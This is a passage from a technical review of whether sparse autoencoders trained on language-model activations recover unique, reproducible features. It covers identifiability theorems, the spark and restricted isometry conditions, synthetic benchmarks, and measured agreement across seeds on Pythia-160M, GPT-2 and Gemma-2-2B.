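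That matters for the small synthetic test by Song and colleagues, which used 16 true features, $k = 3$ and 50,000 random samples. This is far short of 940,800, but setting the random-draw formula equal to 50,000 gives $\beta = 0.045$. Theory therefore predicts a unique dictionary for this test with a probability of at least 95%. (The proof uses uniformly distributed activation values and the experiment used Gaussian ones, which should make no difference.)

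The same solution does not work for language models. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 500 million tokens of text, or $5 \times 10^8$ samples. The smallest number in the right-hand column of the table is more than $10^{170}$ times larger.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so real data might determine a dictionary with far fewer samples. Garfinkle and Hillar showed that most supports need not occur. For example, suppose 16 features are arranged in a 4 × 4 grid and $k = 4$. If the data contain only the eight supports formed by the rows and columns, each feature is still the only one shared by its row and column. Text plausibly contains enough combinations to isolate common features in this way. The theorem still requires more than $(k-1)\binom{n}{k}$ codes for each support that does occur, because the proof must cover every support that an alternative dictionary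 might use.

Their theorem also covers the case where the learned dictionary is too large, which matters because nobody knows how many features a language model has. In the grid example, a learned dictionary with 20 vectors is guaranteed to contain at least 12 of the 16 true ones, because each extra vector lowers the guaranteed number by one.

### Whether TopK SAEs meet the conditions

Song and colleagues list three conditions under which the theorem would apply to TopK SAEs: exact sparsity, near-zero reconstruction error on data that include the witness set, and a "round trip" property of the encoder.

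A TopK SAE's codes are exactly sparse by construction. But the theorem also assumes that at most $k$ features produced each data point, and the activation function cannot make that true. If a token has 100 features present, an SAE with $k = 40$ will still return 40 active latents for it.

SAEs do not reach near-zero error on real activations. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents and $k = 40$, scaling the inputs to length one. The mean squared error was 0.166, so the error vector was typically about 0.4 times as long as the input. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it is impossible to verify whether the data include the witness set, because this depends on the unknown codes behind the activations.

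The round trip property requires that decoding any $k$-sparse code $f$ and encoding the result returns $f$. This implies the spark condition, because if two $k$-sparse codes satisfy $Df = Df'$, the encoder receives the same vector in both cases, and its single output must equal both $f$ and $f'$.

However, when $k$ is 2 or more, no overcomplete SAE with the usual encoder can have this property exactly. The encoder applies a linear map $W$ and keeps the $k$ largest values. For it to return every active latent's value unchanged, whatever the values of the others, each latent's encoder row must have a dot product of 1 with its own decoder vector and 0 with every other decoder vector. In matrix form, $WD$ must be the $n \times n$ identity matrix, which has rank $n$. But $WD$ has rank at most $m$, the dimension of the activation space, and $m < n$ because the SAE is overcomplete.

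An approximate round trip is possible, and it would be enough to establish the spark condition. If the spark were $2k$ or less, two $k$-sparse codes with no active latents in common would have the same reconstruction. These codes are so far apart that the encoder's single output for that reconstruction would differ from at least one of them by more than 70% of that code's length. A round-trip error below 70% would therefore rule this out, but only if it held for every $k$-sparse code, including codes with negative entries, which ordinary TopK SAEs never output. Researchers can test only a sample of these codes.

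For these reasons, Song and colleagues treat a high PW-MCC on a language model as empirical evidence of approximate consistency, not as a consequence of the theorem. When two SAEs disagree, at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed, but the disagreement doesn't show which one. The theorem also doesn't establish whether training will find the dictionary that fits the data or stop in a local optimum.

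### One dictionary with two sets of codes

The earlier definition of near identifiability is weak on its own. Decoder vectors have length one, and activations are bounded if the inputs are, so any two SAEs agree if the tolerances are large enough. The definition becomes informative only once a theorem or measurement shows how small the tolerances can be.

Nelson and colleagues prove that matching dictionaries do not guarantee matching codes. The simplest case of their construction has $k = 2$ and four vectors in a plane:

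$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (0, 1), \quad d_3 = \frac{(1, \kappa)}{\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}}, \quad d_4 = \frac{(\kappa, 1)}{\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}},$$

with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Let $\kappa = 0.5$ and take the input $(1, 1)$. One encoder can represent it as $d_1 + d_2$, and another as $0.745\,d_3 + 0.745\,d_4$. Both codes reconstruct the input exactly with two positive activations, yet they have no active latent in common. The theorem states that, for a dictionary of this kind, every continuous $k$-sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs all inputs equally well. If the data use the plane at all, the two encoders activate different latents on some inputs.

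The theorem uses dictionaries constructed to have this problem. In the general construction, all the vectors lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, and three of them lie in one plane, so the spark is at most 3. The alternative encoder can be any continuous function, including one that an SAE's linear encoder could not compute. The theorem therefore shows that a PW-MCC of 1 is compatible with different codes, but whether trained SAEs have such dictionaries is an empirical question.

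### A guarantee that tolerates error

The spark condition takes no account of how close the vectors are to being dependent. Two vectors one degree apart are independent, but with a small reconstruction error an SAE could use either in place of the other. The restricted isometry property (RIP) measures how much room there is. A dictionary has this property at level $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

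for every code $z$ of a given sparsity. In words, a code and its reconstruction have nearly the same length. If two decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, $\delta$ must be at least 0.9.

To see why this helps, suppose that two $k$-sparse codes $z$ and $z'$ both reconstruct an input to within a distance $\epsilon$. Their reconstructions are then at most $2\epsilon$ apart. If the inequality holds for codes with up to $2k$ active latents, it applies to $z - z'$, and we get

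$$\lVert z - z' \rVert \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the codes can differ by at most 0.11 if $\delta = 0.2$, but by as much as 0.5 if $\delta = 0.96$.

Checking RIP directly would mean examining every combination of latents. For 4,096 latents, there are about $3 \times 10^{96}$ sets of 40. Nelson and colleagues therefore propose an approximate version, which requires the inequality only for combinations that the data produce. For a pair of inputs, the inequality must hold for all codes that use only latents active on at least one of the two. A guarantee based on this property holds only for the SAE's training distribution.

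They also need the codes to be varied enough, which they express as two assumptions:

- **Rich supports.** For every latent, there are pairs of inputs on which it is the only active latent they have in common. For every two latents, there are also pairs of inputs with no active latents in common, where each input activates one of the two. Latents that always occur together violate this.
- **Diverse activations.** Whenever $k$ latents are active together, their values vary freely enough to fill a region with $k$ dimensions. If the "French" and "legal" features were always equally strong, the data would determine the sum of their directions but not the directions themselves.

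Now take two SAEs that satisfy all this and reconstruct every input to within $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, there is a one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of their latents, with signs $s_i$, such that

$$\lVert d_i - s_i d'_{\pi(i)} \rVert \le 2\left(1 + \frac{2}{\alpha}\right)\frac{2\sqrt{k}\,\epsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2}.$$

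Here $\zeta$ measures the diversity of the activations. The same pairing aligns the codes, also with an error proportional to $\epsilon$, so both the dictionaries and the codes become identical as the reconstruction error goes to zero. Like Hillar and Sommer's proof, this one matches the subspaces of the two SAEs and then uses their intersections to match individual vectors.

How small does $\epsilon$ have to be? The theorem requires

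$$\epsilon \le \frac{\zeta\,(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt{k}\,(\alpha + 2)}.$$

For inputs of length one, the most favorable case is $\delta = 0$, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\zeta$ about 1. The error limit is then $1/(24\sqrt{k})$, or 0.0066 for $k = 40$. The TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had a typical error of about 0.4, roughly 60 times the limit, so the theorem doesn't apply to them and we can't use it to predict whether they should be stable.

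It's also hard to tell whether a trained SAE meets the approximate RIP condition. Nelson and colleagues effectively add up each vector's squared cosines with the other vectors in a pooled set, then average these sums over the set. The average was 0.183 for the TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. But the theorem depends on the worst case, which an average can hide. Suppose a set of 80 vectors contains two identical ones and all other pairs are perpendicular. The average is 0.025, but $\delta$ is 1, so the guarantee no longer holds.

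After a conference accepted their paper, Nelson and colleagues had to correct the proof because their original diversity assumption was too weak. They found the problem while formalizing the argument in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The proof needs $k$ diverse inputs that share a support in both SAEs, but the original assumption guaranteed a shared support in only one of them. Lean has now checked the error bounds under a version of the assumptions without probabilities. The step that derives this version from the diversity assumption above still relies on an ordinary written proof.

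Nelson and colleagues name three obstacles that separate ordinary SAEs from this theory, and they designed a modified SAE to address them.

The most concrete obstacle is that ReLU and TopK SAEs allow only positive activations. To represent a feature that can point either way, such an SAE needs two latents with opposite decoder vectors, $d$ and $-d$. If one input activates the first latent and another input activates the second, the pooled set contains both. Since $d + (-d) = 0$, the approximate RIP condition fails. The SAE may still be using the two latents consistently, so this failure limits where the theorem applies more than it shows that the codes are ambiguous.

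Another obstacle is that unique codes require well-separated dictionary vectors. Reconstruction loss has no term that keeps the vectors apart, and researchers know little about how well separated they are in practice.

The last obstacle is that the encoder's single pass may be too simple to find the best sparse codes. The rank argument above shows that such an encoder cannot return every sparse code exactly.

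### What disagreement and agreement imply

If two runs both learn vectors close to a true feature direction, those vectors must also be close to each other, whether or not any of these conditions hold. Let $t$ be the true direction, and let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors that the two runs have learned for it. The angle between $a$ and $b$ is at most the angle from $a$ to $t$ plus the angle from $t$ to $b$. So if both vectors have a cosine of at least $c$ with $t$ (for $c$ above 0.71), their cosine with each other is at least $2c^2 - 1$. For $c = 0.95$, each vector is within 18.2 degrees of $t$, so they are within 36.4 degrees of each other and have a cosine of at least 0.805.

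If the cosine between $a$ and $b$ is $s$, the one further from the truth has a cosine of at most $\sqrt{(1+s)/2}$ with $t$. For example, if $s = 0.3$, at least one run has a cosine of at most 0.81 with $t$.

This limit is generous because both runs can reach it only if $t$ lies exactly halfway between them. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated errors would be nearly perpendicular, so two runs that each had a cosine of $c$ with $t$ would have a cosine of about $c^2$ with each other. The table compares the two cases.

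| Cosine between the runs | Highest possible cosine with the truth for the worse run | Cosine with the truth if the errors are unrelated and equally large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.55 |

This assumes that $a$ and $b$ represent the same true feature. A latent with no match above 0.805 in the other run may be a poor estimate of a true feature, an estimate of no true feature, or an excellent estimate of one that the other run missed. In each case, at least one of the SAEs has failed to recover the full list of true features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

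Agreement between runs does not show that SAEs have found the model's true features. Song and colleagues warn that highly consistent dictionaries can still lead to explanations that are plausible but unfaithful to the model. Suppose that a model has two perpendicular features that are always present together and equally strong in the training text. An SAE can represent both with one latent pointing halfway between them, which reconstructs the activations perfectly with fewer active latents. If two runs both learn this latent, their versions have a cosine similarity of 1 with each other but only 0.71 with either true feature. The runs could still satisfy all the assumptions of Nelson and colleagues' theorem, because those assumptions concern the learned latents, not the features behind the data. Training more SAEs on the same text would only produce more agreement, so a researcher would need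 inputs that contain one feature without the other to discover the mistake.

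## Tests on synthetic data whose true features are known

To test whether SAEs that learn similar features have also learned the true ones, researchers build artificial activations from features they choose. They train several SAEs on this data and measure how closely the learned features match across SAEs and how closely they match the true features.

### An SAE of the right size

Song and colleagues start with a true dictionary of 16 features, each a random vector in 8 dimensions. To make a sample, they pick three features at random, multiply each by a Gaussian random number, and add the results. They train SAEs with 16 latents on 50,000 such samples, using five seeds, and set $k = 3$ for the TopK SAEs. The TopK SAEs therefore match the data in both number of features and sparsity.

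Random vectors in 8 dimensions have a spark of 9, which is above $2k = 6$, so theory predicts a unique dictionary here with probability at least 95%, as calculated earlier.

The TopK SAEs came close to the true dictionary, with a GT-MCC of 0.97. The ReLU SAEs reached 0.72 during training but fell to 0.63 by the end. For both, PW-MCC tracked GT-MCC during training and ended at a similar value. This agreement is the main evidence that PW-MCC can substitute for GT-MCC when the true features are unknown.

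The ReLU result is even worse than it looks, because two random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.6 by a rough calculation. In only 8 dimensions, every vector has a fairly close neighbour among 16 others.

However, the comparison may be unfair to ReLU SAEs. About half of the Gaussian activation values are negative, so a ReLU SAE would need 32 latents for the 16 features, one for each sign. In their proofs, Song and colleagues use a TopK encoder that selects the values largest in magnitude and keeps their signs. If the TopK SAEs in the experiment did the same, they had an advantage unrelated to seeds. On GPT-2, by contrast, Gerasimov and colleagues found that features were more stable in ReLU SAEs than in TopK SAEs. The synthetic result is therefore weak evidence that TopK SAEs are generally more consistent.

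### Too many or too few latents

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so a real SAE almost certainly has the wrong number of latents. Song and colleagues tested both kinds of error with TopK SAEs, $k = 8$ and five seeds:

| | True features | Latents | GT-MCC | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many latents ("redundant") | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too few latents ("compressive") | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

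In the redundant case, each SAE recovers nearly all the true features, yet the runs agree much less well with each other. This is partly because the two scores average over different latents. When the dictionaries differ in size, GT-MCC counts only as many pairs as the smaller one has vectors, here the 80 latents matched to true features, while PW-MCC counts all 160 latents. If the 80 matched latents agree between runs at about 0.90 (0.95 squared, the value expected from unrelated errors), the 80 spare ones must average only about 0.64 for the overall score to be 0.77.

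When Song and colleagues ranked the latents by their similarity to the true features, the similarity stayed high well past the 80th, so many of the spare latents were near-duplicates of latents the SAE already had. Duplicates lower PW-MCC if different runs duplicate different features. Suppose there are two true features, "French" and "date", and each SAE has four latents. One run learns French three times and date once, and the other learns French once and date three times. Both contain the complete true dictionary, so GT-MCC is 1. But one-to-one matching can make only one French pair and one date pair. It has to pair the first run's other two French latents with the second run's other two date latents. If the French and date directions are perpendicular, those two pairs have zero similarity and PW-MCC is 0.5.

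Nearest-neighbour matching would give the same two SAEs a score of 1, because every latent has an exact counterpart in the other dictionary. A large gap between the scores from the two matching rules is therefore a sign of duplicates. On real SAEs the two rules have given nearly the same results, so such duplication probably explains little of the disagreement between SAEs trained on language models.

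In the compressive case, 80 latents cannot represent 800 features separately, so each run has to leave features out or blend several into one latent, and different runs can do so differently. Both scores fall, and even the GT-MCC of 0.75 overstates how well the SAEs recovered the true features. Song and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 20-dimensional activations and got a GT-MCC of 0.74 and a PW-MCC of 0.62. In 20 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.66 with the nearest of 800 others, so SAEs that had learned nothing would score about 0.66 on GT-MCC. They would score only about 0.5 on PW-MCC, where each latent has 80 candidates instead of 800. Much of the difference between the two scores therefore comes from the number of candidates.

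The same experiments show that agreement between runs can rise without any gain in accuracy. Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into groups and drew all the features in each sample from a single group. As they increased the number of groups from one to 100, PW-MCC rose from 0.62 to 0.67 while GT-MCC stayed at about 0.74. They describe PW-MCC as a practical lower bound on GT-MCC, and it was the lower of the two in all of these runs. But the bound does not hold in general, because PW-MCC would be higher in the earlier example, where every run learned the same blend of two features.

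### Common and rare features

So far every feature was equally common, but in text a few words and concepts are very common and most are rare. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided 800 features into 10 clusters of 80 and made the $i$-th cluster's probability $p_i$ proportional to $1/i$. Each sample used eight features from one cluster. They trained SAEs with 80 latents, matched the latents to the true features, and counted how many went to each cluster. The count $D_i$ approximately followed

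$$D_i \approx 80 \cdot \frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta \approx 1.34 .$$

Because $\beta$ is above 1, common clusters get disproportionately many latents. The most common cluster is 10 times as frequent as the rarest, but the formula gives it about 36 latents and the rarest fewer than two. The SAEs also recovered the features of common clusters more accurately. We should expect this from training on squared error, since a latent that improves the reconstruction of common samples reduces the total error more than one that does the same for rare samples.

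Song and colleagues infer that a single SAE can be too large for some concepts and too small for others. Moderately common features should recur reliably, while very common ones might have duplicate latents and rare ones should differ from run to run or be missing. However, their cluster experiments cannot show the duplicates, because one-to-one matching never assigns a cluster more latents than it has features. Even the most common cluster had only about 36 latents for its 80 features.

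Another experiment used a model with a wider range of frequencies, with 400,000 features in 50,000 clusters and again eight features per sample, to train TopK SAEs with 1,000 latents. Latents that were active more often had closer matches in the other runs. This relationship was weak when the SAEs had only 80 or 160 latents. In the 10-cluster experiment, it nearly disappeared when the frequencies were much more unequal, with $p_i$ proportional to $1/i^2$.

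In the large model, a cluster contains eight features on average, so a sample from a typical cluster uses all or nearly all of its features at once. If eight features always occur together with freely varying strengths, the data determine the eight-dimensional space they span but not the eight individual directions. Some of the disagreement in this experiment may therefore come from features that always occur together rather than from rarity.

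Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar preference for common features without using clusters. They packed 3,200 random feature directions into 100 dimensions, so that there were 32 times as many features as dimensions, and made about 20 features active in each sample. Their SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. Besides TopK, they tested three other designs:

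- BatchTopK keeps the largest activations in a whole batch, so the number per input can vary.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold.
- Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size, so that the first latents must reconstruct the input without help from the later ones.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK matched three of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The true dictionary meets the spark condition for $k = 20$, so its ambiguity did not cause these failures. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on every sample leaves training less room to find other solutions.

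They then varied how often the features occurred, making the most common up to about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so reconstruction quality did not show how many features each had missed.

Korznikov and colleagues compared their SAEs with the true features, not with each other, but their result also bears on consistency across seeds. If every run recovers the common features accurately, the runs must agree on those features, but they need not agree on the ones they all miss. Given this and Song and colleagues' results, common features in a language model should recur more reliably than rare ones, and an average over all latents should hide the difference.

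### Features that share a plane

Besides rarity, geometry could cause instability. Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether instability arises when several true features lie in a space with too few dimensions to keep them apart.

Three features in a plane violate the spark condition when $k$ is 2 or more. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are not parallel, any third vector in their plane is $v_3 = a v_1 + b v_2$ for some numbers $a$ and $b$, so the three are linearly dependent, like the earlier vectors for French, legal and French legal text.

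Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary of 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty were generic vectors, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each sample was the sum of eight features, each with a strength of one. They trained TopK SAEs on these samples using several seeds. The generic features reappeared in nearly every run and closely matched the true vectors. The planar features reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25 and matched less closely. The same difference appeared when they changed $k$ or the number of dimensions the 20 features shared.

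The vectors the SAEs learned for the planar features were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those for the generic features, and the spaces they spanned were more similar between runs than chance would predict. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the space is reproducible, but the seed determines which directions within it an SAE uses.

Differences in direction within the plane cannot fully explain the figure of 0.25, at least if it was measured with the paper's standard threshold of 0.7. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of nearly 46 degrees, so a latent in the plane would match about a quarter of all the directions in it. If another run had 20 latents pointing in random directions in the plane, the probability that at least one matched a given direction would be above 99%. We would expect a rate of 0.25 if the other run had only one latent there. Most of the latents that should have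 represented planar features therefore probably pointed partly out of the plane, perhaps because they blended planar and generic features. In a shared space with more dimensions, differences in direction could produce low reappearance rates without such blending.

A further test by Gerasimov and colleagues helps show whether training is stuck in a local optimum here or several dictionaries are equally good. They selected samples in which exactly one unstable latent was active and subtracted the contributions of all the other active latents. If the SAE has represented the generic features correctly, the remainder is approximately one true planar feature. They clustered these remainders into 20 groups with a standard method and replaced the unstable decoder vectors with the group averages. The new vectors were substantially closer to the true features, so the SAE had not used all the information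 in the data about individual directions.

Fixing the new vectors in place and retraining the encoder did not improve the reconstruction. This suggests that using the true directions would do little to improve the SAE's reconstruction, and that better optimization alone would not have found them. The evidence is inconclusive because the new vectors only partially recovered the planar features. The method also requires knowing how many planar features there are, which is impossible with a real model.

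The experiment shows that a shared low-dimensional space is enough to make features unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues note that the result does not prove every unstable feature in a real SAE arises this way.

### More realistic benchmarks

All of these experiments assume that an activation is a sum of fixed directions, with nothing left over. Most also assume that features occur independently, and all of them set $k$ to the true number of active features or to its average. With a real model, researchers have to guess $k$. Song and colleagues report that both GT-MCC and PW-MCC fall when $k$ is too high or too low, and they suggest choosing the $k$ that gives the highest PW-MCC.

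Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, relax several of these assumptions at once. Their standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the same number of dimensions as Pythia-160M. It differs from the simpler datasets in four main ways:

- **Frequency.** The features' frequencies follow a power law, and the number active varies between samples, with an average of 34.
- **Correlation.** Some features tend to occur together.
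- **Hierarchy.** About two thirds of the features form trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features with the same parent exclude each other.
- **Size.** The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models are probably too small as well.

No design recovered the features completely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to it and computed its F1 score, which is 1 if the latent is active exactly when the feature is. The best design, Matryoshka, averaged about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain enough information to do better.

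They trained each SAE from five seeds, and for most designs the scores varied so little that the spread is invisible in their plots. The seeds may still have produced different dictionaries, because two SAEs can get the same GT-MCC by recovering different sets of features equally well.

The ranking of designs also depends on the data. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary more in their dataset, SAEs with an L1 penalty had the highest GT-MCC, whereas the ReLU SAEs in Song and colleagues' small test had scored barely above chance. The same change lowered every design's F1 score, a loss that a dictionary score such as PW-MCC would not measure. The learned directions became more accurate, but the latents became worse at detecting when a feature was present, because weak activations are hard to tell apart from interference.

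Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the benchmark as a minimum test, since an SAE that fails when every feature is a single direction is unlikely to work on a real model. They acknowledge that some concepts in real models may not be single directions, and that the benchmark simplifies the correlations and hierarchies among features. They also had to guess the number of features and the strength of the correlations, because nobody has measured these in a language model.

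A dataset like this could provide a much harder test of whether agreement between runs tracks agreement with the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used this dataset to audit common measures of SAE quality, checking whether SAEs that match the true features better also score higher. One measure, how well removing latents corrects a biased classifier, was negatively correlated with that match when the test removed many latents. The audit's six evaluations did not include PW-MCC, so the evidence that it tracks GT-MCC still comes mainly from Song and colleagues' much simpler data.

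## How many features recur when training is repeated on a language model

Three groups of researchers have retrained SAEs on small open language models and reported very different results: 42% of features shared, a mean cosine similarity of about 0.80, and an average reappearance probability of about 75%. Much of the difference comes from how they trained and scored their SAEs.

### Three experiments

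Paulo and Belrose trained their main SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. (An MLP is the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector separately.) Two of these SAEs, with 32,768 latents each, shared 42% of their features under the strict rule, which requires the encoder and the decoder to give the same match. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%.

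They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added SAEs. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero, so some latents would probably stay unmatched even with many more SAEs.

The 35% figure also shows that some latents recur far more reliably than others. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each of the other eight SAEs, only about 1% would have no match in any of them ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). Since about a third had none, the other two thirds must have matched roughly 65% of the time on average.

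Song and colleagues worked with the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. They trained seven designs of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, 500 million tokens and three seeds. They repeated this on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, with 65,536 latents and two seeds. For each design they tried six levels of sparsity and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC:

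| Design | Pythia-160M | Chosen setting | Gemma-2-2B | Chosen setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | $k$ = 20 | 0.79 | $k$ = 80 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | $k$ = 20 | 0.74 | $k$ = 80 |
| Gated | 0.74 | penalty 0.06 | 0.70 | penalty 0.04 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | $k$ = 20 | 0.58 | $k$ = 80 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | penalty 0.025 | 0.57 | penalty 0.025 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | target 40 active | 0.74 | target 40 active |
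| ReLU | 0.47 | penalty 0.06 | 0.57 | penalty 0.03 |

A Gated SAE computes whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates, and P-Anneal gradually changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training.

Gerasimov and colleagues used far more seeds, training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream. Each had 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, and training used 1 billion tokens. On average, a feature of one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs) and about 10% were unstable (at most 5%). The remaining 38% must have reappeared in roughly 60% to 67% of the other SAEs on average to produce a mean of 75%.

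In a control experiment, most features of SAEs trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights were unstable over a wide range of cosine thresholds. The agreement on the trained model therefore reflects something GPT-2 learned, and not only the shared SAE training procedure.

### Why the headline figures are not comparable

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues | Gerasimov and colleagues |
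|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-160M | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Output of sixth MLP | Residual stream, layer 8 | Residual stream, layer 7 |
| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million | 1 billion |
| Measure | Share that pass the strict rule | Mean decoder cosine | Share with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 |
| Result for TopK | 42% | 0.82 | 75% |

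The results of Song and colleagues and of Gerasimov and colleagues may differ less than they appear to. In the earlier table of matched pairs from Pythia-160M, 83% had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% reached 0.7. The share that did could easily be near the 75% found on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose's encoder test can only lower their count, while their one-to-one matching makes little difference.

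Song and colleagues also chose their settings using the same agreement score they reported. Their 0.82 is good evidence that high agreement is possible, but someone who chose $k$ for another reason should expect lower agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues' main SAEs had 64 active latents per token instead of 20, and in their tests a higher $k$ made features less stable.

Paulo and Belrose found the least agreement, even though they trained on 16 times as many tokens as Song and colleagues. Longer training raises agreement, so training length cannot explain their result. Their wider dictionaries and stricter rule are more likely causes. Their choice of MLP outputs may also matter, but its effect is inconsistent. They found that SAEs on MLP outputs agreed more than SAEs on the residual stream in GPT-2 and in SmolLM, another small model, but not in Pythia.

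### Dictionary width

When Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents and kept everything else fixed, the shared fraction fell. One plausible reason is that a wider dictionary can include rarer features, which are harder to learn reliably. Another is that each latent gets less training, because with $k$ and the number of tokens fixed, doubling the number of latents halves the average number of tokens on which each one is active.

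Gerasimov and colleagues obtained less uniform results when they varied width across three models and three layers of each. The table gives the percentages of stable and unstable features for their smallest and largest dictionaries:

| Model | Layer | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 33.9 | 38.7 | 21.9 | 8.8 |
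| GPT-2 | 7 | 44.7 | 43.2 | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 48.4 | 43.3 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 42.1 | 63.4 | 13.6 | 4.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 51.3 | 31.6 | 6.2 | 46.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 46.1 | 45.6 | 6.4 | 11.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7 | 65.3 | 58.8 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 56.3 | 48.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18 | 68.1 | 50.9 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The stable share fell in seven of the nine cases, which broadly supports Paulo and Belrose. But the unstable share also fell in four cases, so widening a dictionary sometimes increased the share of features between the two extremes. In layer 4 of GPT-2 and of Pythia, the wider dictionaries had a larger stable share and a smaller unstable share.

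Small differences in this table deserve little weight, because GPT-2's layer 7 with 16,384 latents has 44.7% stable features here and 52.2% in the main experiment, even though the setting appears to be the same. The jump to 46.8% unstable features in Pythia's layer 7 is far too large to dismiss for that reason. But the neighbouring layers show no similar jump, so a training failure that left many latents unused seems more likely than a general effect of width.

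Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs seem to diverge as scale increases. They base this partly on the shared fraction, which was lower for Llama than for the smaller models. But the Llama SAEs also had more latents, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of dictionary width. At a fixed width of 16,384, the stable share was higher in every Gemma-2-2B layer tested than in any layer of the two smaller models. Song and colleagues' best TopK score was also nearly as high on Gemma as on Pythia, even though the Gemma SAE had four times as many latents. So there is some evidence that wider dictionaries have less reproducible features, but little evidence that larger language models do.

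### The number of active latents

Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as $k$ rises. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2, where raising $k$ from 32 to 80 reduced the stable share of features from 62% to 50% and increased the unstable share from 5% to 12%. Reconstruction improved over the same range, from 86% to 90% of the variance explained, so a researcher who increases $k$ to improve it should expect less reproducible features.

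The lowest $k$ is not always best, however. Song and colleagues tried values from 20 to 640. On Pythia the smallest value gave the highest PW-MCC, but on Gemma $k = 80$ beat both 20 and 40. The Gemma result fits their synthetic experiments, in which recovery of the true features suffered when $k$ was too high and suffered more when it was too low.

### Longer training and more data

All three groups found that agreement increases during training. Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether agreement would eventually become complete by training SAEs on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell to about 10% at 1 billion tokens and then levelled off near 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

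This plateau makes it unlikely that insufficient training explains all of the instability, at least in this setting. It doesn't show whether the remaining instability comes from local optima or from the existence of several equally good dictionaries, because longer training by the same method might not resolve either.

Reconstruction improves with much less training data than agreement does. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Alibaba's larger Qwen3-8B, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They scored reconstruction by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's output and measuring how much of the model's ability to predict text survived, where 1 means all of it. On Gemma, the SAEs trained on 5 million activations scored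 on average less than 0.01 below the reference.

Yet few of their features matched the reference under the strict rule:

| Model | Design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
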